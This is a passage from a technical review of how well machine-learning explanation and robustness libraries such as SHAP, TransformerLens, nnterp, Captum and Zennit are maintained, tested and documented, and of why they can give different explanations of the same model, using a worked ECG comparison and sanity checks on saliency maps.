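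A tool counted as active if its main branch had received a commit in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools were active, 22 were inactive and one was archived. CleverHans, the most popular tool in the sample with more than 6,400 stars, was inactive, so popularity is a poor guide to current maintenance.

An inactive tool may still work. A small program that does one job correctly may need no changes for months, and an old release can still run if the user keeps the old versions of its dependencies. But most of the inactive tools, 12 of 22, were well past the 180-day limit, with their last commit in 2023 or earlier. These tools are more likely to fail on a new computer with current software, and users may then have to make the repairs themselves.

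The researchers also wanted to know how long a tool typically stays active after its first commit. They could not average the lifespans because some tools were still active. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate patient survival, accounts for this by including each tool for as long as it has been observed.

Suppose a study follows ten projects:

1. One project becomes inactive at the age of one year. The estimated share still active is 9/10, or 90%.
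2. Two other projects are still active but only two years old. They leave the calculation at that age, because nobody knows whether they will last longer. Seven projects remain.
3. One of these seven becomes inactive at the age of three. The share that continues is 6/7, so the estimate is now 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%.

Counting the two young projects as having survived to age three would give 80%, and excluding them would give 75%. The method avoids both errors as long as young projects are not systematically better or worse maintained than older ones were at the same age.

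For the 27 robustness tools that were not archived, the estimated median time to inactivity was 40.63 months (about 3.4 years). An estimated 92.44% were still active after one year and 30.42% after five. In January 2026, 18% of tools (five out of 28) were active, which is lower than the five-year estimate because the sample includes tools more than five years old.

This calculation counts the 180 days after an inactive tool's last commit as part of its lifespan. Owotogbe and colleagues also report a second set of results, with a median of 34.7 months and 25.5% of tools still active after five years, but do not explain how it relates to the first. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the second set probably measures the time to the last commit. If so, work on half of the tools had stopped within three years. The sample is small, so all these percentages are uncertain, especially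 at five years and beyond.

It is unclear from this sample which kind of sponsor maintains tools best. In the researchers' table, two of the seven industry tools were active, compared with three of the 20 university tools, but their text counts five industry tools and 22 university tools. Reclassifying one or two tools could change the comparison considerably, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from it.

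Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, studied software that detects or reduces bias in models. They report that 53% of the projects became inactive within three years, and that projects linked to industry or other non-academic organisations were maintained most consistently. The percentage is approximate, because the paper gives the number of projects as 50, 61 and 62 in different places, but it is similar to the result for robustness tools. An assurance team that expects to use a research library for a decade should therefore plan for its maintainers to leave.

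Interpretability libraries could be better or worse maintained than robustness tools. Developers of robustness tools have to keep up with new attacks as well as new versions of PyTorch, whereas the formula for integrated gradients has not changed since 2017. But libraries for examining the internals of language models have to keep adding support for new architectures. Inactivity can also be temporary. SHAP's releases, for example, made it look neglected in spring 2023, but it recovered a few months later.

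### Maintenance scores for six time-series libraries

Peter and colleagues' review of time-series software gives maintenance scores for interpretability libraries, but only for the six that remained from an initial 589 repositories. Poor maintenance was only one of the reasons the others were excluded.

In December 2025, the researchers ran five GitHub searches, with phrases such as "xai time-series" and "explainable-ai evaluation", which returned 750 entries, including duplicates. Their filter for stars and forks measures popularity, and a new project may be well maintained but not yet popular. Some of the later requirements, such as support for time series, are unrelated to upkeep. The researchers also rejected all the libraries that the six depend on, including Captum, which they excluded because it does not specifically support time series.

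They rated the six from 0 to 5 for active maintenance and for interaction with the community, using criteria from an earlier survey.

| Library | Last update | Stars | Maintenance | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSInterpret | November 2025 | 144 | 5 | 4 |
| SIGN-XAI-2 | December 2025 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Quantus | July 2025 | 631 | 5 | 4 |
| time_interpret | September 2025 | 71 | 5 | 4 |
| tsCaptum | November 2024 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
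| XTSC-Bench | October 2023 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Four of the six had been updated in the 180 days before the search, a much larger share than among the robustness tools. The comparison is unfair, though, because Peter and colleagues set out to remove unmaintained projects. XTSC-Bench still passed their filter with the minimum four stars, although it had not been updated for two years.

There is also reason for some caution about the scores. SIGN-XAI-2 received the highest marks of the six, despite having six stars and no forks. Two of the reviewers, Gumpfer and Hannig, co-wrote the paper that the review cites for this library. The criteria were fixed in advance, which limits the room for favouritism, but an independent rating would be more convincing.

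XTSC-Bench is a greater risk than its small amount of code suggests, because it takes its explanation methods from TSInterpret and its evaluation measures from Quantus. Developers updated both libraries in 2025, but the XTSC-Bench code that connects them still dated from 2023. The latest versions of all three may therefore no longer work together. Installing the 2023 versions may avoid that problem, but the user then misses all later corrections to TSInterpret and Quantus.

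## How are the libraries tested and documented?

A regularly updated library can still compute wrong numbers, so its developers also need tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. Such answers are easy to write down for a program that sorts a list, but they are usually unavailable for an explanation of a real model. The ventilator network in the healthcare safety case, for example, has 25 input features, so an exact Shapley calculation for one patient would cover 2²⁵ subsets of them, or about 33.6 million. If a fast program gave the patient's sedation level a score of 0.31, a tester would have no exact score to compare it with.

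Developers of interpretability libraries face what software engineers call the oracle problem, the lack of a source of right answers to test against. They instead check their code using simpler models, mathematical properties, other programs and results from earlier versions. These checks test only whether the code follows its formula.

### Substitutes for a known answer

Testers can check a library on models simple enough to solve by hand. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (3, 4), with a background mean of (0, 0), SHAP should return 6 and 4. A program that swapped the two features would return 4 and 6 and fail the test. The tester has to choose the numbers carefully, because with f = x₁ + x₂ at (3, 3) both scores are 3 and the test would miss the swap. Similarly, the faulty formula for integrated gradients in Potts's notebook would pass any test that used a baseline of zero.

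For slightly larger models, a computer can work through every subset of features. SHAP added a BruteForceExplainer in October 2019 for testing on small problems. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so developers can calculate the exact scores and compare them with those from a faster program. But tests on small models run only part of the code. A linear model has no branches, for instance, so a test on one cannot show that a program for decision trees mishandles missing values.

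When developers can't compute the correct scores, they can check a property that all correct scores must have. SHAP scores and their starting value must add up to the model's output, which a library can check on the user's own model. Suppose a tree outputs 2 for a patient whose blood test is missing, but the explanation program takes the wrong branch and explains an output of 8. The total is then 8 instead of 2, so the check fails. Like the completeness check for integrated gradients, this check would not detect scores swapped between features.

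SHAP's developers added this check to TreeExplainer and DeepExplainer in November 2019, but not to the PyTorch version of DeepExplainer until October 2023. They have also had trouble deciding how large a difference to allow. Releases in December 2019 and March 2025 both corrected limits that were too strict, and the second also fixed a false alarm caused by a numerical overflow. False alarms give users a reason to turn the check off, but loosening the limit lets more small errors through.

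A failed check doesn't show what caused the failure. SHAP's *Issues*, the project's public list of bug reports and requests, includes an April 2024 entry about DeepExplainer scores that did not add up to a TensorFlow model's output. Such a failure could come from a bug in the library or from a type of layer it does not handle properly.

Regression tests compare new results with stored results from an earlier version. SHAP's developers added a set of stored scores in version 0.52.0, when they also rewrote the connection to the library's compiled code, a change that could easily have altered results by accident. A regression test shows only that the results have stayed the same, so if the stored scores are wrong, the test passes while the error remains and fails when somebody fixes it.

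### Tests that run on every change

Many projects use continuous integration, which runs tests automatically when a contributor proposes a change. Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues (2021) report in *Alibi Explain* that the tests for Alibi, the library they developed at Seldon, run under several versions of Python and check whether the code is correct and the algorithms converge.

Convergence matters for methods that search for an answer, such as Alibi's counterfactual methods, because even a correctly written search can stop before it finds an altered input that reverses the prediction. Klaise and colleagues do not report how much of the code the tests cover or which faults the tests have found, so their paper is evidence that Alibi had a testing routine but not of how well it worked.

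According to SHAP's *Contributing guidelines*, anyone who fixes a bug or adds a feature should also add a test for it, and at least one person should review each change. The project accepts AI-generated code if contributors disclose it and understand every line as if they had written it. A test added with a fix helps prevent the same bug from returning, but it usually covers only the case somebody already noticed.

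TransformerLens has three kinds of tests, which differ in how much of the system they run. Unit tests check single functions, mostly without loading a model. Integration tests check several parts together on one or two small models, and acceptance tests run complete models such as GPT-2. According to the *Contributing* page, developers should use even smaller models than GPT-2 where possible, because the machines that run the automatic tests have no graphics processors. Tests on such small models could miss a fault that appears only when a large model runs on several graphics processors.

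Some of TransformerLens' acceptance tests no longer run. In September 2026, the repository's guidance for AI coding agents, *AGENTS.md*, listed three test files as quarantined, including the one for HookedTransformer, the library's original model loader. According to the file, changes to this loader therefore "land untested at the acceptance level". The public Contributing page gives the command for running the acceptance tests but does not mention the quarantine. Researchers who rerun an older study with HookedTransformer in a current release should compare some of its results with those from the release the study used.

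Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, gives a rough idea of how much remains untested. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* reports 66% coverage for the file that contains this loader. An earlier report, TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*, shows a higher figure for what appears to be the same file. Neither report explains the difference. A test can execute a line without checking its result, so even high coverage would not prove the code correct.

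### Comparing a wrapped model with the original

Developers can check TransformerBridge, the newer loader, against a reference, because each adapter wraps a Hugging Face model that they can also run on its own. Larson reports that version 3.0 included tests that compare each adapter's outputs with the original model's. The results go into a public table of supported models. Anyone who contributes an adapter must also include a test that its logits agree with the original model's.

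Two correct programs that do the same calculation will rarely agree to the last digit, because computers round numbers and adding them in a different order can slightly change the total. Small bugs can cause differences of the same size, so TransformerLens forbids contributors from blaming rounding without evidence.

Rounding matters more in mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral, which score their feed-forward blocks, called experts, and send each token through only the few with the highest scores. If two experts competing for the last place score 0.5001 and 0.5000, a rounding error can reverse their order and send the token through a different expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page reports a test of Mixtral with 16-bit numbers, in which the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. An error of this size would hardly affect a patching experiment in which the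 score changes by 2, but it could hide an effect of a few thousandths or be mistaken for one.

Hardware can also change the results. According to TransformerLens' *Tests* guidance, the library uses the CPU on Apple computers unless the user allows the GPU, because the GPU can produce different results without warning. A report that gives the library version but not the hardware may therefore omit the cause of a difference in results.

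A library's outputs can match the original model's even when its hooks are in the wrong places. For example, if an adapter labeled the attention block's output as the feed-forward block's output, the logits would still match exactly, because reading an activation does not change the computation. But a researcher who used that hook for patching would draw a conclusion about the wrong component.

The original model's code can also contain errors. Hugging Face's *Release v5.6.0* notes describe a fix to how the code for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text, encodes positions in still images. An adapter that exactly matched the earlier code would have passed the comparison despite reproducing the error.

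### nnterp's checks on loading

Most tests run on the developers' machines, with versions of other packages that the developers chose. nnterp also runs four checks on the user's machine whenever it loads a model. Dumas lists them as follows:

1. The outputs of the model's components have the expected shapes.
2. The attention probabilities add up to 1, if the user has turned on access to them.
3. Changing an activation changes the model's output.
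4. Skipping layers preserves causality.

The second check can reveal that nnterp has picked the wrong variable inside the attention code, such as the raw scores from which the model computes the probabilities. The third detects an intervention that has no effect, for example because it changed a copy of the activation. Dumas does not describe the fourth check in detail, but presumably it tests that skipping layer 5 can affect layer 6 but not layer 4.

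All four checks could pass even if nnterp mixed up a model's attention and feed-forward blocks, because both return outputs of the same shape and changing either normally affects the prediction. The package also includes a longer set of tests that users can run on models the developers have never tried.

The shape check proved useful when transformers 4.54 stopped wrapping the activations of Llama and Qwen layers in a tuple, a Python container for several items. For a batch of prompts, these activations form a tensor, an array of numbers indexed by prompt, token and position in the token's vector. In Python, `output[0]` gives either the first item of a tuple or the first slice of a tensor, so old scripts could still run but would select only the first prompt's activations.

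Suppose a batch has two prompts with two tokens each, and each token's vector has two numbers:

- Prompt A: (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- Prompt B: (5, 6) and (7, 8)

A researcher wants to make a steering vector by averaging the last token's vector over the prompts, and writes `output[0][:, -1].mean(0)`. The index `[:, -1]` keeps everything along the first dimension and takes the last entry along the second.

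| Step | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | Both prompts | Prompt A only |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | The last token of each prompt: (3, 4) and (7, 8) | The last number of each token in prompt A: 2 and 4 |
| Average | (5, 6) | 3 |

Adding the correct vector, (5, 6), to the activation (1, 1) gives (6, 7). After the update, the script has the single number 3 instead of a vector. PyTorch adds 3 to every entry, which gives (4, 4). The model continues with the wrong activation and no error message.

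A script that overwrites `output[0]` would fail differently, because it would now change only the first prompt. In a batch of 32 prompts that should all respond equally, the average effect would shrink to 1/32 of its true size, and an important component could look irrelevant. A quick trial on one prompt might miss the fault, because some scripts would still give the right result.

nnterp's shape check, which caught the change on the first day, does not depend on what the user's script does next. In the example, it would expect three dimensions and find only two if the code still selected item 0. Scripts that use nnterp's `layers_output` command need no correction, because it handles both formats. Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in "many interpretability experiments" but does not identify any, so it is unclear how many published results it affected.

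A change of format can also cause an obvious failure, which is less dangerous than a script finishing with the wrong numbers. When a SHAP release changed the shape of its scores, explainerdashboard, a package that displays explanations on a web page, stopped working for some users, and its automatic tests failed. The developer published a fix, but one user still got the error after installing it.

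Developers who build on Hugging Face's Transformers library now have less time to test each update. According to the *pypi transformers 5.0.0* release notes, Hugging Face has published minor releases weekly since version 5, rather than every five weeks. TransformerLens requires Transformers 5.4.0 or later, and its developers warn that any minor release can break an adapter. They run extensive tests when they raise this minimum, but they set no maximum, so users can install a newer release than any the developers have tested.

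### Faults in SHAP's release notes

SHAP's release notes list faults that its tests missed. Of the 18 bug fixes in version 0.52.0, only one, to the GPU version of TreeExplainer, clearly corrects the scores SHAP computes. Another changes how the permutation method limits its number of model runs, which could affect the accuracy of its scores, and a third corrects measurements in SHAP's benchmark for comparing methods. The rest concern crashes, plots, warnings and other small repairs.

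The table lists corrections since 2024 that could matter to someone who has used SHAP scores as evidence.

| Release | Fault | What a user would have seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52.0, May 2026 | The GPU version of TreeExplainer could send missing values down the wrong branch, and its totals were off for some XGBoost models with several classes | Ordinary-looking scores |
| 0.51.0, March 2026 | One method for tree models failed with small background datasets | "Not a number" instead of a score |
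| 0.47.1, March 2025 | Scores for missing data in tree models were wrong with newer versions of scikit-learn | Ordinary-looking scores |
| 0.47.0, March 2025 | KernelExplainer had "logit errors" | Not stated |
| 0.44.1, January 2024 | The calculation of interactions (joint effects of two features) was wrong for CatBoost regression models | Probably ordinary-looking scores |

Two of these faults involve missing data, which is common in hospital records but easy to leave out of a test with invented numbers. The notes omit the size of the errors and the release that introduced them. A hospital that used SHAP in 2024 could not tell from the notes alone whether its results were affected. It would have to read the discussion of the fix or recalculate the scores with a corrected release.

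Someone who read only the summaries could also miss a relevant fix. The summary of version 0.44.1 describes it as a patch for the display of force plots, a type of SHAP chart. The correction to the CatBoost calculation appears only in the list below that summary.

Plotting faults leave the stored scores intact but can mislead readers. Version 0.47.0 corrected a summary plot that showed the wrong figure for models with several classes, and version 0.48.0 fixed one that displayed only one feature. Anyone who used such a plot in an assurance case needs to redraw it but can reuse the scores. Packaging faults are usually harmless to results. For example, the developers released version 0.49.1 because they had failed to publish 0.49.0 properly.

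SHAP has many users who can find faults, and its developers publish the corrections, so this record does not mean that it is less reliable than other libraries. A library with fewer known faults may have fewer people looking for them.

### Documentation

Users can get wrong results from correct code if the documentation misleads them. SHAP's TreeExplainer, for instance, returns scores in different shapes for different kinds of two-class model, so someone who copied a line from an example for one kind could select the wrong numbers for another. SHAP's developers clarified this difference in version 0.51.0. In version 0.47.0, they also corrected column numbers in the tutorial on tree models.

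Warnings are part of the documentation, and they can have bugs. SHAP contained a warning about large datasets that could never appear, because the program never reached the line that displayed it. A contributor moved it to the right place in version 0.52.0. According to a bug report from February 2024, users could set the scale of the scores with the `link` option of SHAP's general command, but TreeExplainer ignored it. The report was still open that May.

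Alibi's documentation lists which models, data and tasks each method supports and whether it needs training data. According to Klaise and colleagues, its contrastive explanation method does not support categorical variables, such as blood type, in tables. Alibi also stores the settings with every explanation, a record they call an audit trail. Their example records a threshold of 0.95 and a seed of `None`. Because the user did not fix the random numbers, repeating the explanation with the same threshold might give a different result. The example also lacks the version of Alibi, which the user would have to record separately.

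Many people learn a library from its notebooks, which combine text with code and results, but these tutorials can stop running. In June 2023, the SHAP contributor thatlittleboy opened an issue titled "Notebooks are outdated / non-runnable". The developers had repaired many notebooks by December 2023, but in March 2024 a user reported that version 0.45.0 had broken a PyTorch example. The issue was still open in May 2024, and its status in October 2026 is unconfirmed. Version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, still included updates to old notebooks, almost three years after the issue was opened.

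SHAP's developers ask contributors to restart a notebook and run it from the beginning before submitting it. This reveals code that works only because of something the author ran earlier and then deleted, but it can't show whether the notebook will still work a year later, when another package has changed. TransformerLens also automatically runs some of its notebooks and the short examples in its reference pages, and compares the results with those printed in the text. If a new release changes one of these results, the test fails and the developers can correct the code or the text.

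Unlike TransformerLens, SHAP does not use semantic versioning and has never published a major release, so users cannot tell from the version number that 0.45 changed the format of some scores. They have to read the section on breaking changes in the release notes. SHAP's developers try to give notice before they remove a feature.

The TransformerLens migration guide shows old and new code side by side. A typical script needs a different import and loading command, but `run_with_cache` and many other commands stay the same. The examples also include the extra line that restores the old weight processing. If a user left that line out, even a shape check would not reveal the omission.

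## Do two libraries give the same explanation of the same model?

Developers who have no correct scores to test against can run a second library on the same model and compare the results. If the scores differ, the libraries calculated them differently, though neither necessarily has a bug. Peter and colleagues made this comparison for an ECG classifier in August 2026. Four attribution methods gave identical explanations in different libraries, but the explanations from a fifth, integrated gradients, had little in common.

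### The ECG test

Peter and colleagues trained a network to recognise right bundle branch block. They trained it for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on unprocessed 12-channel recordings from PTB-XL, a large ECG collection. They then computed integrated gradients for this network through TSInterpret, which calls Captum, and through SIGN-XAI-2, which calls Zennit, using an all-zero baseline and 50 steps in both cases.

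For one patient, only the Zennit-based picture highlighted the M-shaped pattern. To check whether this patient was an exception, the researchers used two measures to compare the scores for 443 test cases.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares the order of the scores and ignores their size. It is 1 if both libraries rank every moment of the recording in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For n scores without ties, the formula is

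ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / [n·(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a moment's two ranks. For example, two libraries might rank five moments like this:

| Moment | Rank in library A | Rank in library B | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. The ECG results were similar, with a mean of −0.14, a median of −0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.11. None of the 443 cases had a correlation above 0.5. A moment's rank in one library therefore barely predicted its rank in the other.

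The Jaccard overlap covers only the highest scores, in this case the top 5%. It is the number of moments that both libraries place in their top 5%, divided by the number that at least one of them does. The mean was 0.26. If a recording had 1,000 scores, each library would pick 50, and an overlap of 0.26 would mean that they had about 20 in common, which is fewer than half. Two random selections would share two or three, for an overlap of about 0.03. The Jaccard overlap is more relevant than the rank correlation for a cardiologist who sees only the highlighted parts of a picture, because the rank correlation also includes all the moments with scores near zero.

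It is unclear which recordings the 443 cases were. Peter and colleagues describe the test set as 10% of 3,316 recordings, which is about 332. Their accuracy of 96.98% also fits the smaller number, since 321 correct answers out of 331 would produce it and no number out of 443 would. The extra recordings probably don't affect the conclusion, because the correlations were low throughout, but anyone repeating the test would not know which recordings to use.

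### The methods that agreed

The other four methods gave identical explanations once the researchers matched the parameters. Saliency is the gradient at the input. Occlusion and feature ablation replace parts of the input, and deconvolution passes a signal back from the output to the input, dropping negative values on the way.

Such agreement is strong evidence if different code produced the two results. The paper does not say which libraries the researchers paired for each method. According to its appendix, both TSInterpret and SIGN-XAI-2 offer saliency and occlusion, so the researchers could compare Captum with Zennit on those methods. TSInterpret lacks deconvolution and SIGN-XAI-2 lacks feature ablation, so the comparisons on those two methods must have involved different libraries. For deconvolution, the only other candidate among the six is Quantus, which has no methods of its own. If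 Quantus takes deconvolution from Zennit, the test compared Zennit with itself.

The researchers left out methods whose parameters or machine-learning frameworks differed between libraries. They caution that their test can't show how common such disagreements are, so one disagreement among five methods does not mean that 20% of methods disagree.

### What could cause the gap

Two explanations of supposedly the same model can differ because of different code, settings or numerical rounding, or because the model was retrained. Retraining cannot be the cause here, because both libraries explained the same trained network. Rounding errors are normally far too small to reorder the scores in hundreds of recordings. That leaves code and settings, and Peter and colleagues do not establish which was responsible.

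The researchers matched the baseline and the number of steps, but other settings can matter more, such as which output each library explains. For a classifier, Captum explains the output of the class that the user selects by number. Zennit weights the gradients of all the outputs, using each output's own value as its weight unless the user supplies the weights.

Suppose a network has two outputs, "ill" = x₁ and "healthy" = x₂, and receives the input (2, 3). With a zero baseline, integrated gradients for "ill" gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of 0. With Zennit's default output weights and the usual multiplication by the distance from the baseline, the scores are 2 and 4.5, so x₂ gets the higher score even though it has no effect on "ill". Supplying the weights (1, 0) restores the scores of 2 and 0.

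The multiplication could also explain the difference, since Captum lets users turn it off. With a zero baseline, multiplying reverses the sign of a score wherever the ECG trace is below zero. If one program multiplied and the other did not, their rankings could be almost unrelated.

The wrappers can also change the scores. FZI, the German research institute behind TSInterpret, documents the relevant options in *TSR*. Unless the user turns it off, the wrapper applies temporal saliency rescaling, which scores each moment and each channel by masking them one at a time, then multiplies the two scores. Someone who asked for integrated gradients and left this option on would get a different explanation. According to FZI, the wrapper and the plotting command also both normalise the scores by default. If normalisation only divides all the scores by the same positive number, it preserves their order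 and so cannot explain the low rank correlation.

Peter and colleagues do not state which release of SIGN-XAI-2 they used, so a reader can't tell which code computed the picture with the M. TimeXAIgroup's *SIGNed XAI for Image and Time Series Models*, the project page for release 0.15.10, does not list integrated gradients among the supported methods. The project page for an earlier release does, and it describes a PyTorch version that uses Zennit "with custom hooks". Zennit can integrate modified gradients instead of ordinary ones if a user or wrapper configures it to.

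The agreement on saliency makes some of these causes less likely. If the researchers compared saliency in the same two wrappers, both must have used the same gradient for the same output, with the rescaling off. But users configure each method separately, so the settings for integrated gradients may still have differed.

The integration rule is a less likely cause of disagreement. Captum uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature by default, and Xplique uses the trapezoid rule. With 50 steps, different rules usually give similar scores unless the gradient changes sharply along the path. The number of steps would matter more to someone using the defaults, which are 50 in Captum and 20 in Zennit and the OpenXAI Project's wrapper.

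### Checks that would locate the cause

Peter and colleagues report no further tests of the gap, but four short ones could narrow it down:

1. **Add up the scores.** This completeness check has to come before any normalisation. In the two-output example, the faulty total is 6.5, although the output for "ill" rose by only 2. In Captum's introductory example, the difference is less than 0.000001. Zennit's manual describes no option for reporting it, but the user can run the model on the baseline and the real input and do the subtraction.
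2. **Bypass the wrappers.** The researchers could call Captum and Zennit directly with the same settings. If the results then agreed, the cause would lie in the wrappers or in the options that they pass on.
3. **Explain a linear formula.** Integrated gradients gives the same scores for a linear formula whatever the integration rule and number of steps. A formula that reads a single moment in channel V1 is especially useful, because that moment should get the whole score. This would reveal swapped channels, which the first check misses.
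4. **Use 500 steps instead of 50.** If the gap shrinks, the approximation of the integral was at least partly responsible.

These tests would also keep an assessor from judging the explanations by the textbook pattern alone. If the Captum-based scores had the right total and the Zennit-based scores did not, the assessor would have reason to distrust the picture with the M, however convincing it looked. A numerical check is also preferable because two of the researchers helped to develop SIGN-XAI-2.

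### Scores for the explanations themselves

Some libraries also compute metrics that rate an explanation's quality, and these can disagree even when the explanation is exactly the same. Le, Nauta and colleagues, in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (2023), tested a metric called infidelity. It changes the input, uses the explanation to predict how much the output will fall, and squares the error of that prediction. The metric is the average over many changes:

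infidelity = average of [I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Here I is the change to the input x, φ is the list of scores, and I·φ is the sum of each feature's change times its score. A lower value is better.

The researchers took one image of a handwritten digit and used Quantus to explain a network's prediction with three methods. They then measured the infidelity of these explanations with the metric's original program and with three libraries, all at their default settings.

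| Program | Integrated gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |

Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the way each program changes the input by default. For example, suppose f = 2x and an explanation wrongly gives x a score of 3. Lowering x by 1 reduces the output by 2 instead of the predicted 3, so the squared error is 1. Lowering x by 10 reduces the output by 20 instead of 30, so the squared error is 100, and the same explanation has 100 times the infidelity.

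All four programs ranked the three methods in the same order, but the gaps between the methods differed. Saliency's infidelity was about 1.3 times that of integrated gradients in Captum and 216 times in Quantus. If an assurance case required an infidelity below 5, integrated gradients would meet the requirement when engineers used InterpretDL and fail it when they used Captum. Le and colleagues therefore advise against comparing values from different libraries, but they consider comparisons within one library useful. Their experiment used a single image, so the ranking might not hold for others.

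In 2026, Peter and colleagues found that Quantus and time_interpret gave consistent values, but they could compare only one metric, the area under the ROC curve. It measures how well the scores separate the parts of an input that somebody has already marked as relevant from the rest. This result does not contradict the earlier one, because the metric depends only on the order of the scores and does not change the input, so it has no default of the kind that affected infidelity.

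Libraries also name metrics inconsistently. Le and colleagues found that Avg-Sensitivity in Quantus and Sensitivity in Captum are the same metric, while Peter and colleagues list two different metrics called Sufficiency, one in Quantus and one in time_interpret.

### Rounding errors

For most trained networks, the small rounding differences between two correct programs hardly matter. In *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022) ran Inception V3, a pretrained image classifier, on several computers at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. For one photograph, the probability of "cocker spaniel" was 0.567626 on a CPU and 0.567619 on a GPU. The explanations, which highlighted regions of the image, were the same on all the computers.

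Mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral are more sensitive to rounding errors, because these can change which experts process a token. In an ordinary layer, an input error of 0.0001 usually causes a similarly small output error. But if an error that size reverses the ranking of two experts with nearly equal scores, the token goes to a different expert. If the first expert would have added 0.8 to a number in the residual stream and the second adds −0.3, the output changes by 1.1, and later layers use the altered value.

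Most tokens do not have such closely matched experts, so the errors are uneven. A typical error, such as the 0.002 that TransformerLens reports for Mixtral's logits with 16-bit numbers, is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. Someone comparing two libraries on such a model should first run it in both without intervention and record how much the logits differ. A patching effect about as large as that difference could be rounding error. TransformerLens suggests storing the numbers with more precision or loading the model without weight processing.

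Expert selection can also cause integrated gradients to fail the check that its scores add up to the change in output, even when the code is correct. The model's output can jump where it switches experts, and the gradient on either side does not include that jump.

### Training the model again

Researchers who cannot get a model's weights sometimes train their own copy from the published description. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich tested how closely such a copy matches the original. They trained a small network on 2,000 photographs to tell cats from dogs, and fixed every random seed they could find. Repeated training on the same computer produced identical networks. The same code and seeds gave completely different weights on different computers, although accuracy was similar (84.9% on a graphics processor and 83.6% on an ordinary one).

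The two copies also disagreed about a photograph of a chow dog. The copy from the graphics processor classified it as a dog with a probability of 88%, and the other classified it as a cat with a probability of 76%. The explanations also highlighted different regions of the image. Both explanations could be accurate here, because they describe different networks.

A second, more complex network gave repeatable results only on ordinary processors. To make it repeatable on a graphics processor, the researchers had to replace some of its layers, and the result had "little in common" with the original. Both networks were small and unoptimised, so larger models may behave differently. But an assessor who wants to check an explanation still needs the trained weights file, because the training code and seeds may produce a different model.

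### What a paper has to state

Le and colleagues ask researchers who report a metric to give the library's version and the settings they used, as well as the metric's name. The same applies to the explanations. The ECG test shows how much a careful paper can still leave out:

| What a reader needs to know | What Peter and colleagues state |
|---|---|
| Model | The architecture, training data and number of epochs |
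| Inputs | Full-length, unprocessed recordings, but with an unexplained number of test cases |
| Method and its settings | Integrated gradients, zero baseline, 50 steps; no integration rule |
| Output explained | Not stated |
| Software | The names of both wrappers and both inner libraries; no versions |
| Rescaling and normalisation | Not stated |

Researchers should also report any default settings they kept, the hardware, the number format, any random seeds, and whether the model was in evaluation mode, which turns off random steps needed only in training. For a language model, they should also report the exact hook and token position, and whether the library processed the weights.

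Researchers can make comparison much easier by publishing the raw scores along with the trained weights and a few of the inputs. Another team could then calculate a rank correlation or check the scores' total, which they cannot do from a coloured picture alone.

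## Does correctly working code make an explanation true?

Suppose two independent libraries give identical scores for an ECG, and the hospital publishes every setting. The agreement is good evidence that both programs follow the formula. It does not establish that the classifier relies on the M-shaped pattern, because the formula may measure something other than that reliance, or the scores may depend very little on what the network has learnt.

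Code can compute integrated gradients exactly as the formula specifies and still mislead the hospital. Suppose a network detects the M and a second sign of the disease in another channel, and outputs the larger signal, here 0.9 for the M and 0.8 for the second sign. With a zero baseline, the M gets a score of 0.9 and the second sign gets 0, because the M is the larger signal along the whole path from the baseline to the input. But if the engineers erased the M, the output would fall only to 0.8, and the diagnosis would probably stay the same. The scores measure how each sign contributed to the output's rise from the baseline, but the hospital wanted to know what the network would do without the M.

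Looking at a heatmap does not reveal such problems. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a surprising heatmap may come from a flawed model that the method explains correctly, or from a sound model that it explains badly. A plausible heatmap is ambiguous too, because the model and the method may both be wrong.

### Explaining a network with random weights

Researchers had often chosen saliency methods for their visual appeal. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test of whether the maps depend on the model. They computed saliency maps for a trained image classifier, replaced the weights of its last layer with random numbers, and computed the maps again. They then randomised the next layer too, and so on back to the input, until the network had lost everything it had learnt. If a map still looks the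 same then, it cannot be showing what the network learnt.

The gradient and Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer, produced clearly different maps after the change. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps throughout, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from these last two methods also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model.

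The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised many layers, and the rank correlation stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. A linear model shows how this can happen. With a zero baseline, each score is the input times the weight:

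| Feature | Input | Trained weight | Score | Random weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | −1.2 | −12 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | −1 | −8 | 0.9 | 7.2 |

A picture that shows only the size of the scores would look similar for both models, with features 1 and 3 bright and feature 2 dark, and would mostly reproduce the input. It would omit the signs of the scores, which show that the two models treat features 1 and 3 in opposite ways.

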